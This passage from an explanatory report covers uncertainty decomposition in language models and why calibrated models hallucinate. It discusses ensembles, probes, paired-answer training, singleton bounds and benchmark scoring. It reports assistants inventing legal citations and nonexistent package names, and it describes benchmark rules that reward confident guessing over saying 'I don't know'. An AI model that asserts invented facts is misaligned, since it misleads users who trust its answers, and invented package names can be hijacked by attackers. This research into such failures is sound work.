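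Error-entropy does not isolate what the model has not learned either. Suppose a text contains only random hexadecimal digits, and a model gives each digit a probability of almost exactly 1/16. Tiny differences in probability determine the ranking, so the correct digit is equally likely to have any of the 16 ranks, and all 4 bits of loss count as error-entropy. If the model gives each digit exactly 1/16, no token ranks above the correct one, and all 4 bits move to the confidence term. In the first case, error-entropy consists of loss that no model could avoid, but it would be the same if the digits came from a hash that the model could not compute.

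### Disagreement between models

Researchers can instead train several models, together called an ensemble, and compare their predictions. If two models give different probabilities in the same context, at least one is wrong, and researchers can tell this without knowing the true probabilities.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure how much of the reducible loss such disagreement reveals. They pool the members' predictions by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the result to add up to 1. If L̄ is the members' average loss and L_pool is the loss of the pooled prediction, then

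L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E).

They call the first bracket the visible part of the uncertainty and the second the invisible part. Suppose two models predict a fair coin, one giving heads 70% and the other 30%. Their average loss is 1.126 bits. Their pooled prediction is 50%, which has a loss of 1 bit, so all 0.126 bits of excess loss are visible. If both models give heads 70%, their pooled prediction is also 70%, and the 0.126 bits are invisible.

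The study made 72 comparisons between publicly available models. Some ensembles contained models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training data. Each Pythia size had six to ten such models, and each size in the DataDecide and Delphi families had three. Others combined models retrained with small changes to the recipe, or paired different generations, such as Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. The largest pair, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, had 671 billion parameters per model. The researchers also trained their own small models, which read text one byte at a time.

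Both parts of the uncertainty shrank as models grew, but the visible part shrank more slowly. In the table, N is the number of parameters, and the brackets show how the projection changes over the range of possible floors.

| Models | Visible part | Invisible part | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | N^(−0.20) | N^(−0.29) | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | N^(−0.16) | N^(−0.24) | 17% (10–20%) |
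| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | N^(−0.15) | N^(−0.26) | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | N^(−0.12) | N^(−0.28) | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | N^(−0.20) | N^(−0.33) | 20% (11–25%) |
| Byte-level models | N^(−0.08) | N^(−0.17) | 13% (11–14%) |

In the Delphi family, making a model ten times larger cuts the visible part of what it could still learn, meaning the part that shows up as disagreement, by about 37%, and the invisible part by about 53%. With the best-fitting floor, the visible share rises from about 9% at 447 million parameters to 13% at 9.7 billion. Even at the largest size, about seven-eighths of what the models could still learn does not show up as disagreement.

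The projections to a trillion parameters are much less certain than the measurements. A formula with one power law for the whole reducible loss fitted the data about as well as separate laws for its two parts. That formula and the law for the visible part cannot both hold indefinitely, because the visible share would eventually exceed 100%.

The disagreement does not depend on the floor, E, but whether the visible share rises with model size also does. If E is zero, the share falls with size in all the public families tested. It rises only if the floor is above a threshold, which is between 0.14 and 0.20 nats per byte depending on the family. The fitted range for E is above these thresholds, but the fit cannot rule out that much of what looks random in text follows rules that no current model has learned. In that case, ensembles might detect a shrinking share of what larger models are missing.

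### The recalibration check

To check whether miscalibration was inflating the reducible loss, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections that used a model's predicted probabilities but not the text. The simplest scaled the confidence of every prediction by the same factor, another adjusted each token separately, and the most flexible was a small neural network. The researchers fitted each correction on some passages and tested it on others.

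The corrections removed less than 1% of the estimated reducible loss in the byte-level models and less than 0.34% of the total loss in 45 public models. This fits the earlier evidence that base models are well calibrated, but it gives only a lower bound on the calibration error, since a better correction might remove more. The test is most convincing for the byte-level models, whose vocabulary of 256 values is small enough to correct in full.

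### Errors that every member shares

Ensemble members usually have the same architecture and training text, so they tend to miss the same patterns. If no member can compute a hash, every member gives each hex digit a probability of 1/16. The members then agree as closely as they do on a random UUID, which makes the loss look like chance. BALD, the most common measure of disagreement, has the same problem. It subtracts the members' average entropy from the entropy of their averaged prediction. People often treat the average entropy as pure chance, but it also includes uncertainty about patterns that no member has learned.

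Johnson and colleagues measured this effect on images. More than 50 people had labelled each picture in their test set, so the researchers could estimate the true probabilities from how often people chose each label. The variance among eight neural networks averaged 0.014, while the actual squared error in their probabilities was 0.053. When the researchers made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the centre of each picture, the error rose to 0.148, but the variance stayed at 0.014.

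Ensembles that take less computation to train reveal even less about what a model has not learned, because their members disagree less. One way to save computation is to train a single model part of the way, then continue from it several times with the data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement found between fully independent models, and that branching with a tenth of training left loses about 82%. Training small adapters on a shared model reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four. The researchers also rewarded models for disagreeing, but this increased disagreement mostly by making the individual models worse, so the pooled prediction barely improved.

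### Signals inside one model

If a model's internal activity differs between random and merely unfamiliar text, researchers may not need an ensemble to tell them apart. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, while "Vänern is" has many, but a small model may be equally uncertain about both.

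The researchers used a larger model to label such cases. They ran LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended and picked tokens where its prediction had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. If LLaMA-30B or 65B had an entropy near zero on the same token, they labeled the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. If the large model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labeled the uncertainty as chance. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the small model's internal activations, to predict the label without access to the large model.

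They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen knowable token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknowable one. Guessing gives 0.5. The LLaMA probes scored 0.93 to 0.94, while the small model's entropy alone scored 0.54. A probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, parliamentary debates and question-and-answer sites without further training. With a pair of Pythia models, of 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code.

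These scores come from a simplified task that left out tokens on which the large model was moderately uncertain. With those tokens included, accuracy for LLaMA-7B paired with LLaMA-65B fell from about 85% to 75%.

A more basic weakness is that the standard is itself a larger model. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the large model has gaps too, and any gap it shares with the small model counts as chance. A hash that neither model can compute gets the "unknowable" label, and so does a stranger's birthday that the large model hasn't learned. The probe predicts what a larger model of the same kind would have learned, which is useful for deciding when to consult one, but it does not show what is truly unpredictable.

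Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adapted this probe to the harder task of predicting how far a small model's probabilities were from a larger reference model's in each context. The table gives R² at the largest size they tested in each family. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than always predicting the average.

| Models | Disagreement in an ensemble | Entropy of one model | Linear probe |
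|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |
| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |

A probe can rank contexts well and still predict the wrong amounts, so the negative scores do not refute the original result. These probes also had only 1,152 contexts to learn from. For the byte-level models, though, entropy gave more accurate predictions than ensembles at every size.

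Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no labels. They gave the model a passage followed by a possible next token, inserted a marker for a new document, and repeated the passage. They expected the model to copy the suggested token if it lacked knowledge, and to change its prediction little if many continuations were reasonable. A small model behaved this way after training on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and others with new random answers each time. On real text, the test reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71 for LLaMA-7B but only 0.53 to 0.54 for Pythia, which is close to guessing. Without the document marker, the LLaMA score dropped to 0.56.

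### Asking the same question twice

Johnson and colleagues train a model directly for this kind of test. They collect two independent answers to each question and train the model to predict the first, then the second after seeing the first. Seeing the first answer would not change the prediction of someone who already knew the true probabilities, so if it changes a calibrated model's prediction, the model had not fully learned them.

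Take two situations in which a model gives heads 50%. In one, it knows that the coin is fair. In the other, the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, both kinds are equally common, and the model cannot tell them apart. Suppose the first toss is heads. For the fair coin, the probability of a second head is still 50%. In the other situation, there is now a 90% chance that the coin favours heads, so the probability of a second head is

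0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The size of this change also shows how wrong the original prediction was. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, and q(y|y) is its probability after the model has already seen y once, then the expected squared error in q(y) is

V = q(y) × [q(y|y) − q(y)].

For the fair coin, V is zero. For the other coin, it is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is the square of 0.4, the distance from 50% to 90% or 10%. The formula works because the two tosses are independent once the coin is fixed, so any link between them in the model's predictions must come from uncertainty about which coin it is. Johnson and colleagues prove that V is correct on average for any model calibrated on pairs.

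The ratio q(y)/q(y|y) also gives an upper limit on false answers. If a calibrated model samples its answers, the share that the true source would never give is at most 1 minus the average ratio. A model that has never seen someone's birthday gives each date a probability q(y) of about 1/365. Two independent records would agree on the date, so after seeing one record, the model should give that date a probability q(y|y) near 1. The ratio is then about 1/365, and the limit on false answers is about 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess would be wrong. If someone asks for a new random UUID, seeing one example does not help predict the next, so the ratio is 1 and the limit is 0.

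This method can also detect when a hash is predictable in principle, even if no model can compute it. Two correct answers to "What is the hash of this message?" are identical, so a model trained on such pairs learns to copy the first answer. The copying shows that the message determines the hash, which neither a scaling fit nor an ensemble of similar models would reveal.

In the test with labelled pictures, the best pair-trained network estimated its squared error as 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. On the harder version, the figures were 0.153 and 0.150. Johnson and colleagues also trained a language model with 19 million parameters on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". For most groups of answers, the share of false statements was slightly below the predicted limit. But some ratios were greater than 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model,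 and a few reached about 10,000, usually when the model had garbled its first answer.

### The need for independent answers

Later work extends the method to other kinds of data. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to numerical measurements, including ones from wind tunnels, where scientists often repeat an experiment anyway. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses more than two independent labels per example. Its method, tested on image classification, guarantees that the estimated chance part matches the real one, averaged over all the cases that receive the same prediction.

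Foglia and colleagues also prove that copying a single answer cannot replace collecting a second one. If the training data repeats each toss, the model learns that the second result always equals the first, and V becomes 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for both the fair coin and the unknown one. V then measures total uncertainty, which combines chance and ignorance.

This makes the method hard to apply to ordinary web text, where most passages have only one continuation and many that seem to offer a second are copies of the first. Developers could collect independent answers to selected questions or generate as many UUIDs as they like, but an election or a football match has only one result. Two journalists would agree on who won, but their agreement wouldn't show how predictable the result was the day before.

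## Why does a well-calibrated model make up facts and identifiers?

If a model has never seen a stranger's birthday, its best prediction gives each of the 365 dates equal probability. That prediction is calibrated, but to write a sentence, the program running the model has to choose one date. The reader sees that date without its probability, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Always choosing the most probable date does not help, because all the dates are equally probable.

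A person who is unsure of a fact can say "I don't know", but a base model rarely does, because it learned from writers who did know. Someone who writes "She was born on" in an obituary knows the date, and a writer who doesn't know it usually leaves the subject out. So the model correctly predicts that a date comes next and is uncertain only about which one. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that ordinary text seldom contains retractions such as "actually never mind, I have no idea".

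"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" illustrates the difference between predicting and writing with an invented post about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful because the person typing knows what the woman ate. If a program writes whole posts from the same probabilities, nearly all of them will be false.

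### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala turned this observation into a theorem. In their simplified setting, each training document contains at most one arbitrary fact, every fact is true, and the model writes without a prompt. They define calibration over pieces of information, not tokens. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated token by token but mostly produced gibberish, so few of their sentences were plausible enough to count as false claims.

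The theorem uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose someone has drawn n facts from a source, with repeats. The chance that the next draw is a new fact is called the missing mass, and Turing estimated it as the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by n. This works because the next draw is new exactly when it matches none of the earlier ones, and each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to have come last. The chance that the last draw is new therefore equals the expected share of the n + 1 draws that have no match.

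A calibrated model has to reserve about this much probability for facts it has not seen. It cannot tell the true unseen statements from the false ones, and far more of the plausible statements are false, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. For at least 99% of training sets, the simplest form of the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

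Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about someone's lunch appear only once. If so, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunch posts it writes.

### Why writing is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues later extended the theory to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They first show that writing without errors is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid examples drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly from a set of plausible ones. To use a language model as the judge, accept an item if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. If the model misjudges a share m of the test, then

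err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and |V| is the number of valid outputs. The term δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between how often real text and the model's own text receive a probability above 1/|E| from the model. An auditor can estimate δ by comparing samples of both kinds of text. It should be small in a base model, for the reasons given in the section on calibration.

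The proof of the formula adds up two kinds of mistake on the test: accepting errors and rejecting real text. Each possible error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model wrongly accepts one, it also writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's share of the test. If the model wrongly rejects a share s of real text, which is s/2 of the test, its own outputs must fall below the threshold with a probability of at least s − δ. Valid outputs can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must come from errors.

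This connection lets researchers apply what they know about why classifiers fail. Sometimes the model is too weak for the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counted correctly. Training text also contains falsehoods that a model can repeat. Even a strong model trained on error-free text fails on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because no pattern distinguishes the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

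### The singleton bound

In the formal model of arbitrary facts, the training text either gives a question's one correct answer or says "I don't know", with fixed probabilities for each question. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

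err ≥ sr − 2/E_min − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E_min is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. They also prove that this bound is nearly as high as it could be. If E_max is the largest number of wrong answers, an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model with

err ≤ sr − sr/(E_max + 1) + 13/√N.

Suppose a model has 100 million training examples about birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong answers to each question. The term 2/364 subtracts 0.5 percentage points from the singleton rate, and the term that depends on N subtracts 1.5. The error rate is therefore at least about 18%, minus any miscalibration, and the calibrated model from the second formula has an error rate of at most 20.1%. With a million examples the lower bound drops to 7.7%, and with ten thousand it is below zero, so it doesn't constrain the error rate.

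These rates cover all questions, including those about famous people that the model gets right. On questions missing from the training data, the calibrated model is wrong 364 out of 365 times when it names a date.

The algorithm behind the upper bound memorises every answer in the training data. For a new question, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training text would, and otherwise picks an answer at random. It therefore abstains as often as the writers lacked the answer, not as often as the model lacks it. Real models usually need to train on a fact many times to store it, so a base model will also get many facts wrong that appeared only once or a few times in its training data.

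The same argument applies when the model lacks computing power. Suppose the text contains questions of the form "What is the decryption of h?", each answered by someone who has the secret key. Without the key, nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one much better than by chance. Let β measure how far a judge beats chance, so that a judge with β = 0 is wrong half the time. If there are M possible messages, the model gives a wrong decryption with a probability of at least

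1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ.

For a secure cipher and 128-bit messages, both β and the fraction are close to zero, so a calibrated model is wrong almost every time. "I don't know" would be a valid answer, but the people who wrote the training text had the key, so they never needed to say it.

### What it takes to abstain

Kalai and Vempala do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable, despite the title of their paper. Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample, a program that answers what it can using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The program makes no errors, but it is not calibrated to the training text.

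Next-token training penalises this kind of caution. Suppose a model that was never trained on a person's birthday gives "I don't know" a probability of 99% and splits the remaining 1% evenly over the dates. When an obituary then gives the date, the model's loss is 15.2 bits, compared with 8.5 bits if it had spread all its probability evenly over the dates. Post-training has to teach the model to say "I don't know" where the training text almost always gives an answer.

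Miscalibration alone does not stop a model from making up facts. A model that answers "1 January" whenever it is asked for a stranger's birthday is badly calibrated and still nearly always wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. If everything in that data is true, a model can produce a falsehood only by innovating. They prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate. More training data does not remove the problem unless the model stops innovating.

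This result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly complete a sum it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow from rules. A useful model therefore has to make new statements when there is a pattern to learn from and abstain when there isn't.

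### Objections to the theory

Kalai and Vempala argue that a calibrated model would make up just as many facts if it produced whole documents at once, because any probability distribution over documents can be rewritten as a series of next-token predictions with the same total loss. They are responding to researchers who attribute made-up facts to writing one token at a time, since a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" must then give a date. Kalai and Vempala accept that the order of writing may matter for a model with limited computation.

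The opposite objection is that every possible model must hallucinate, as Xu and colleagues argued in 2024. The database program is a counterexample, provided that "I don't know" does not count as an error.

The theory also assumes clean training text, and its first version assumes no prompts and one fact per document. Kalai and colleagues respond that real conditions are harder, so error rates should be higher than the bound. That reply works for base models but not for assistants, because post-training can make δ large. In the birthday example, a δ of 0.18 lowers the bound to zero. The theorem therefore explains why base models make things up, but not why assistants still do so after post-training.

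### Changing how often facts appear

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before. Each model learned from 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and then generated 10,000 records of its own. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50%. By the theorem, the share of false records can be that far below the share of facts seen once only if the model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration did rise as both shares rose.

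The researchers then deliberately made some models miscalibrated by counting part of the training data twice. In one set of runs with 5,000 records, counting 312 of them twice sometimes halved the share of false records. Counting every record twice had no effect, because the proportions stayed the same.

Miao and Kearns repeated the experiment by fine-tuning four transformers from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 invented biographies. The clearest result came from T5-Small, on data in which about 28% of facts appeared once. Repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucination worse, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the models. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two families' attention mechanisms respond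 differently to repetition, but they did not test this.

The experiments support the trade-off between calibration and hallucination, but they offer little remedy for an assistant. The researchers measured the hallucination rate in unprompted writing, where a model can avoid errors by writing more often about people whose details it has stored. This does not help a user who asks about a person whose details the model has not stored. When the researchers prompted T5-Small for particular facts, accuracy levelled off after the late repetition, although it kept improving in ordinary training. They also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

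Based on their results, Miao and Kearns question the usual practice of removing duplicates from training data, which increases the share of facts that appear once. But duplicates also make a model more likely to memorise private keys and phone numbers, so developers would have to choose carefully what to repeat.

### Citations, cases and package names

Identifiers are especially easy to make up convincingly. Every legal citation has the same layout, which a model learns quickly and can fill with plausible names and numbers that match no real case. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title, and none got the title or the year right.

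Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and checked 636 of its references. The cited works did not exist for 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's. Those models are long out of date, but the problem persists. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, lawyers submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations, and the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000. The count depends on how many lawyers use AI and how often someone catches the errors, so its growth does not mean that models have become less reliable.

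Software packages are a useful test because anyone can check whether a name is registered. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) examined 576,000 pieces of code written by 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under one of these names and wait for programmers to install it.

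The singleton argument does not explain these cases well. Kalai and Vempala note that the title of a published article usually appears in many places, including catalogues, CVs and other papers' references, so there is no statistical reason for a calibrated model to make titles up. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store them all. The number of exposures probably matters too, because five appearances are often too few for a model to store a title, even though that title is not a singleton.

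The model also spreads its probability differently for package names than for birthdays. When Spracklen and colleagues ran the same prompts ten times, 43% of the nonexistent names came up every time. A model guessing evenly among many possibilities would hardly ever produce the same name all ten times. The model more likely combines familiar parts into the name that such a package ought to have, and gives that name a high probability. A better-trained model could avoid this faulty generalisation by giving the name a lower probability.

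### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it has no stored answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a stranger's birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may give "I don't know" fewer points than a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

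They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and the birthday guess has an expected score of −0.99. At 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Stating the threshold matters because a model can then adjust to it. If the threshold is hidden, a bold model will do best at some settings and a cautious one at others.

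Access to a search engine reduces made-up answers, but the incentive to guess remains when the search finds nothing. The argument shows that the common rules reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's assistants comes from those rules. Measuring that would require training the same model under different rules.

### Teaching a model facts it does not have

Fine-tuning can also encourage guessing. The people who write example answers often include facts that the model has not stored. Training on these answers teaches the model to give specific replies without stored facts to support them. This is the same problem as with obituaries, but in the format the assistant will use to answer questions.

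Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in which fine-tuning on new facts reduced hallucination at first and increased it later. Miao and Kearns cite a study by Kang and colleagues (2024), who also found that training on unfamiliar examples made models hallucinate more. But when the answer given in those examples was "I don't know", the models tended to give that reply to other unfamiliar questions.

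For this to work, a model needs some internal sign of which questions are unfamiliar. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). When a user asks a question, a group of internal features that lead the model to decline is active by default. Other features respond to well-known names and suppress these default features. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name triggered this suppression and the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model declined. They then activated the features for known names, and the model made up a sport for Batkin.

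This mechanism responds to the name, which can be familiar even when the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Such a mechanism could explain why *The Alignment Paradox*, discussed earlier, found that confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects. A model may recognise the name of such a subject but have stored little else about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

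### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions on a broad range of topics that models may decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The October figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

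| Model | Month (2026) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

(Voss gives Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of 4.2%, but the company's own figure is 11%.)

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% covers only the questions it did not answer correctly, so it does not mean that 59% of its answers are false. Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly, and its rate of 4% on the other 52% means that it answered about 2% of all questions wrongly and declined to answer half. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 58% and wrong on about 5%. It attempted about 12 more questions in every hundred than Argon did and got 10 more right, so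 the extra attempts were mostly worthwhile.

The benchmark's overall score appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, since this matches the published scores of both Gemini models. If so, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50% imply that it was right on about 65% of questions and wrong on about 17%. Argon scored 46 with about an eighth as many wrong answers. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

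All these models come from companies that start with next-token training, yet their rates range from 4% to 59%. Most of the difference probably comes from what developers do after that training, which fits the view that only base models have to make things up. The benchmark cannot confirm this because it does not separate arbitrary facts from facts a model could work out.

Some grading has begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% in its Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. For a model with results like Argon's, one more guess would raise the index score only if the guess had a better than even chance of being right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists fewer hallucinations among the reasons for that model's high place in the index. Humanity's Last Exam was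 one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining, but Artificial Analysis also uses a multiple-choice version in which models can now decline to answer. The incentive is still modest, since GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in the index in November despite having the highest hallucination rate in the table.

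## Does training push a model to work out how the text was produced?

Next-token training rewards every reduction in loss, and the lower a model's loss on a text, the more the model must capture of whatever determines that text. For example, a model that could predict every hash digest from the message before it would have to contain something equivalent to the hash function. Whether training pushes a model towards the process behind its data depends in practice on how much computation the model has and whether the process leaves usable traces in the text.

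### Predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list chose two primes, say 83 and 89, and multiplied them to get 7,387. But the page gives 7,387 first, so a model reading from left to right has to factorise it to predict what follows. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer can do the multiplication instantly, but there is no publicly known practical way to reverse it on an ordinary computer. A list of digests, each followed by its message, poses the same problem.

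Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. Scientists can write a results section by reporting what they measured, while a model has to predict the measurements. Predicting exactly which mistake a writer will make takes detailed knowledge of the writer, even though making it takes no skill. People can also spend hours revising a paragraph that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token.

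Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, so human ability sets no upper limit on what training rewards. He did not expect models to factorise huge numbers, though. He also thought it would be surprising if models trained on such a different task ended up thinking like humans.

### What a limited model would learn

The researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that the task's difficulty isn't capped at human level but rejected the argument. He noted that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit of difficulty either. He thought the important question was how a limited system divides its computation among the things it could predict. People would gain a great deal from predicting lottery numbers, he pointed out, and some try, but we learn very little about human abilities from this.

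Yudkowsky imagined someone inventing nonsense words, and a mind that knew this person well enough to assign a 20% probability to the next word they invented. Kulveit replied that a merely very intelligent system would not spend much of its capacity on text introduced as random, because reconstructing how the person chose the words would take far too much data and computation. He also argued that imitating the process behind a writer's systematic errors may be the easiest way to predict them, but that random errors are as hard to predict as lottery numbers.

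Yudkowsky answered that he was rebutting the specific claim that a model trained to imitate human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. To do that, he only had to show that being as capable as a human is not enough to predict human text perfectly. Kulveit accepted this conclusion but still thought comparing the difficulty of the two tasks was a poor way to reach it.

A product determines its prime factors, so under the loss identity a model's loss on them is reducible in the ordinary sense, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. Kulveit objects that training may never reduce it.

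Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in his response on the EA Forum that a language model is best understood as a predictor, but asked where its most useful abilities come from. Suppose a model can either predict the outcome of a news story directly or predict the text of a person reasoning about the outcome step by step. If it does better the second way, part of its ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano thought direct prediction also had strengths, because a model has tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. But he expected imitating human reasoning to be more useful for most economically important tasks.

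Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction is very informative, since models are nowhere near perfect. An example from the same discussion is rock-paper-scissors in which the player sees the opponent's move beforehand, but in encrypted form. The player would have to break the encryption to win every round. A program trained on this game would probably win only a third of the rounds, and the difficulty of perfect play would be no guide to its intelligence.

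### Predictors as simulators

The pseudonymous writer Janus uses the term "simulators" for models trained to predict their data. To write text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Janus compares the model to a law of physics and the people and events in the text to objects that follow the law. Just as the same physics governs a person and a rock, the same model can continue a physicist's lecture or a server log. The model therefore need not have the aims or limits of any writer whose text it continues.

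Yudkowsky contrasted predictors with simulators, but Janus replied that a predictor becomes a simulator once it runs in a sampling loop. The descriptions are compatible because "predictor" refers to the model's probabilities and "simulator" refers to what happens when a program repeatedly draws from them.

Suppose a text lists hash digests, each followed by the message that produced it. Whoever wrote the list only had to choose the messages and run the hash forwards. But a model that writes such a list from left to right has to write each digest first and then find a message that matches it, which means inverting the hash. A real model will write a well-formed digest followed by a message that does not match. With a draft, it could choose the message first, compute the digest and then copy both out in the required order. Without a draft, writing a new list requires inverting the hash, just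 as predicting an existing one does.

### Separating structure from randomness

Finzi and colleagues offer a way to measure how much of a process a limited learner can extract. Time-bounded entropy, described earlier, is the part of the information that still looks random to such a learner. They call the rest epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. For data X and a time limit T, both quantities come from the program P* that minimises

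|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected loss. Only programs that finish within T count. Then

epiplexity S_T(X) = |P*|, and time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

A file of a million version-4 UUIDs has a time-bounded entropy of about 122 million bits, but its epiplexity is only the length of a short program that describes the format. Adding another million UUIDs doubles the entropy but barely changes the epiplexity.

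Their result that secure pseudorandom output looks almost completely random also covers epiplexity. For an output of n bits and any observer limited to polynomial time,

n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c, and S_T ≤ c + nε.

Here c is a constant, and ε is the largest advantage over chance that any efficient test can have in telling the output from true randomness. For a secure generator, nε is negligible, so the output has almost no structure to learn.

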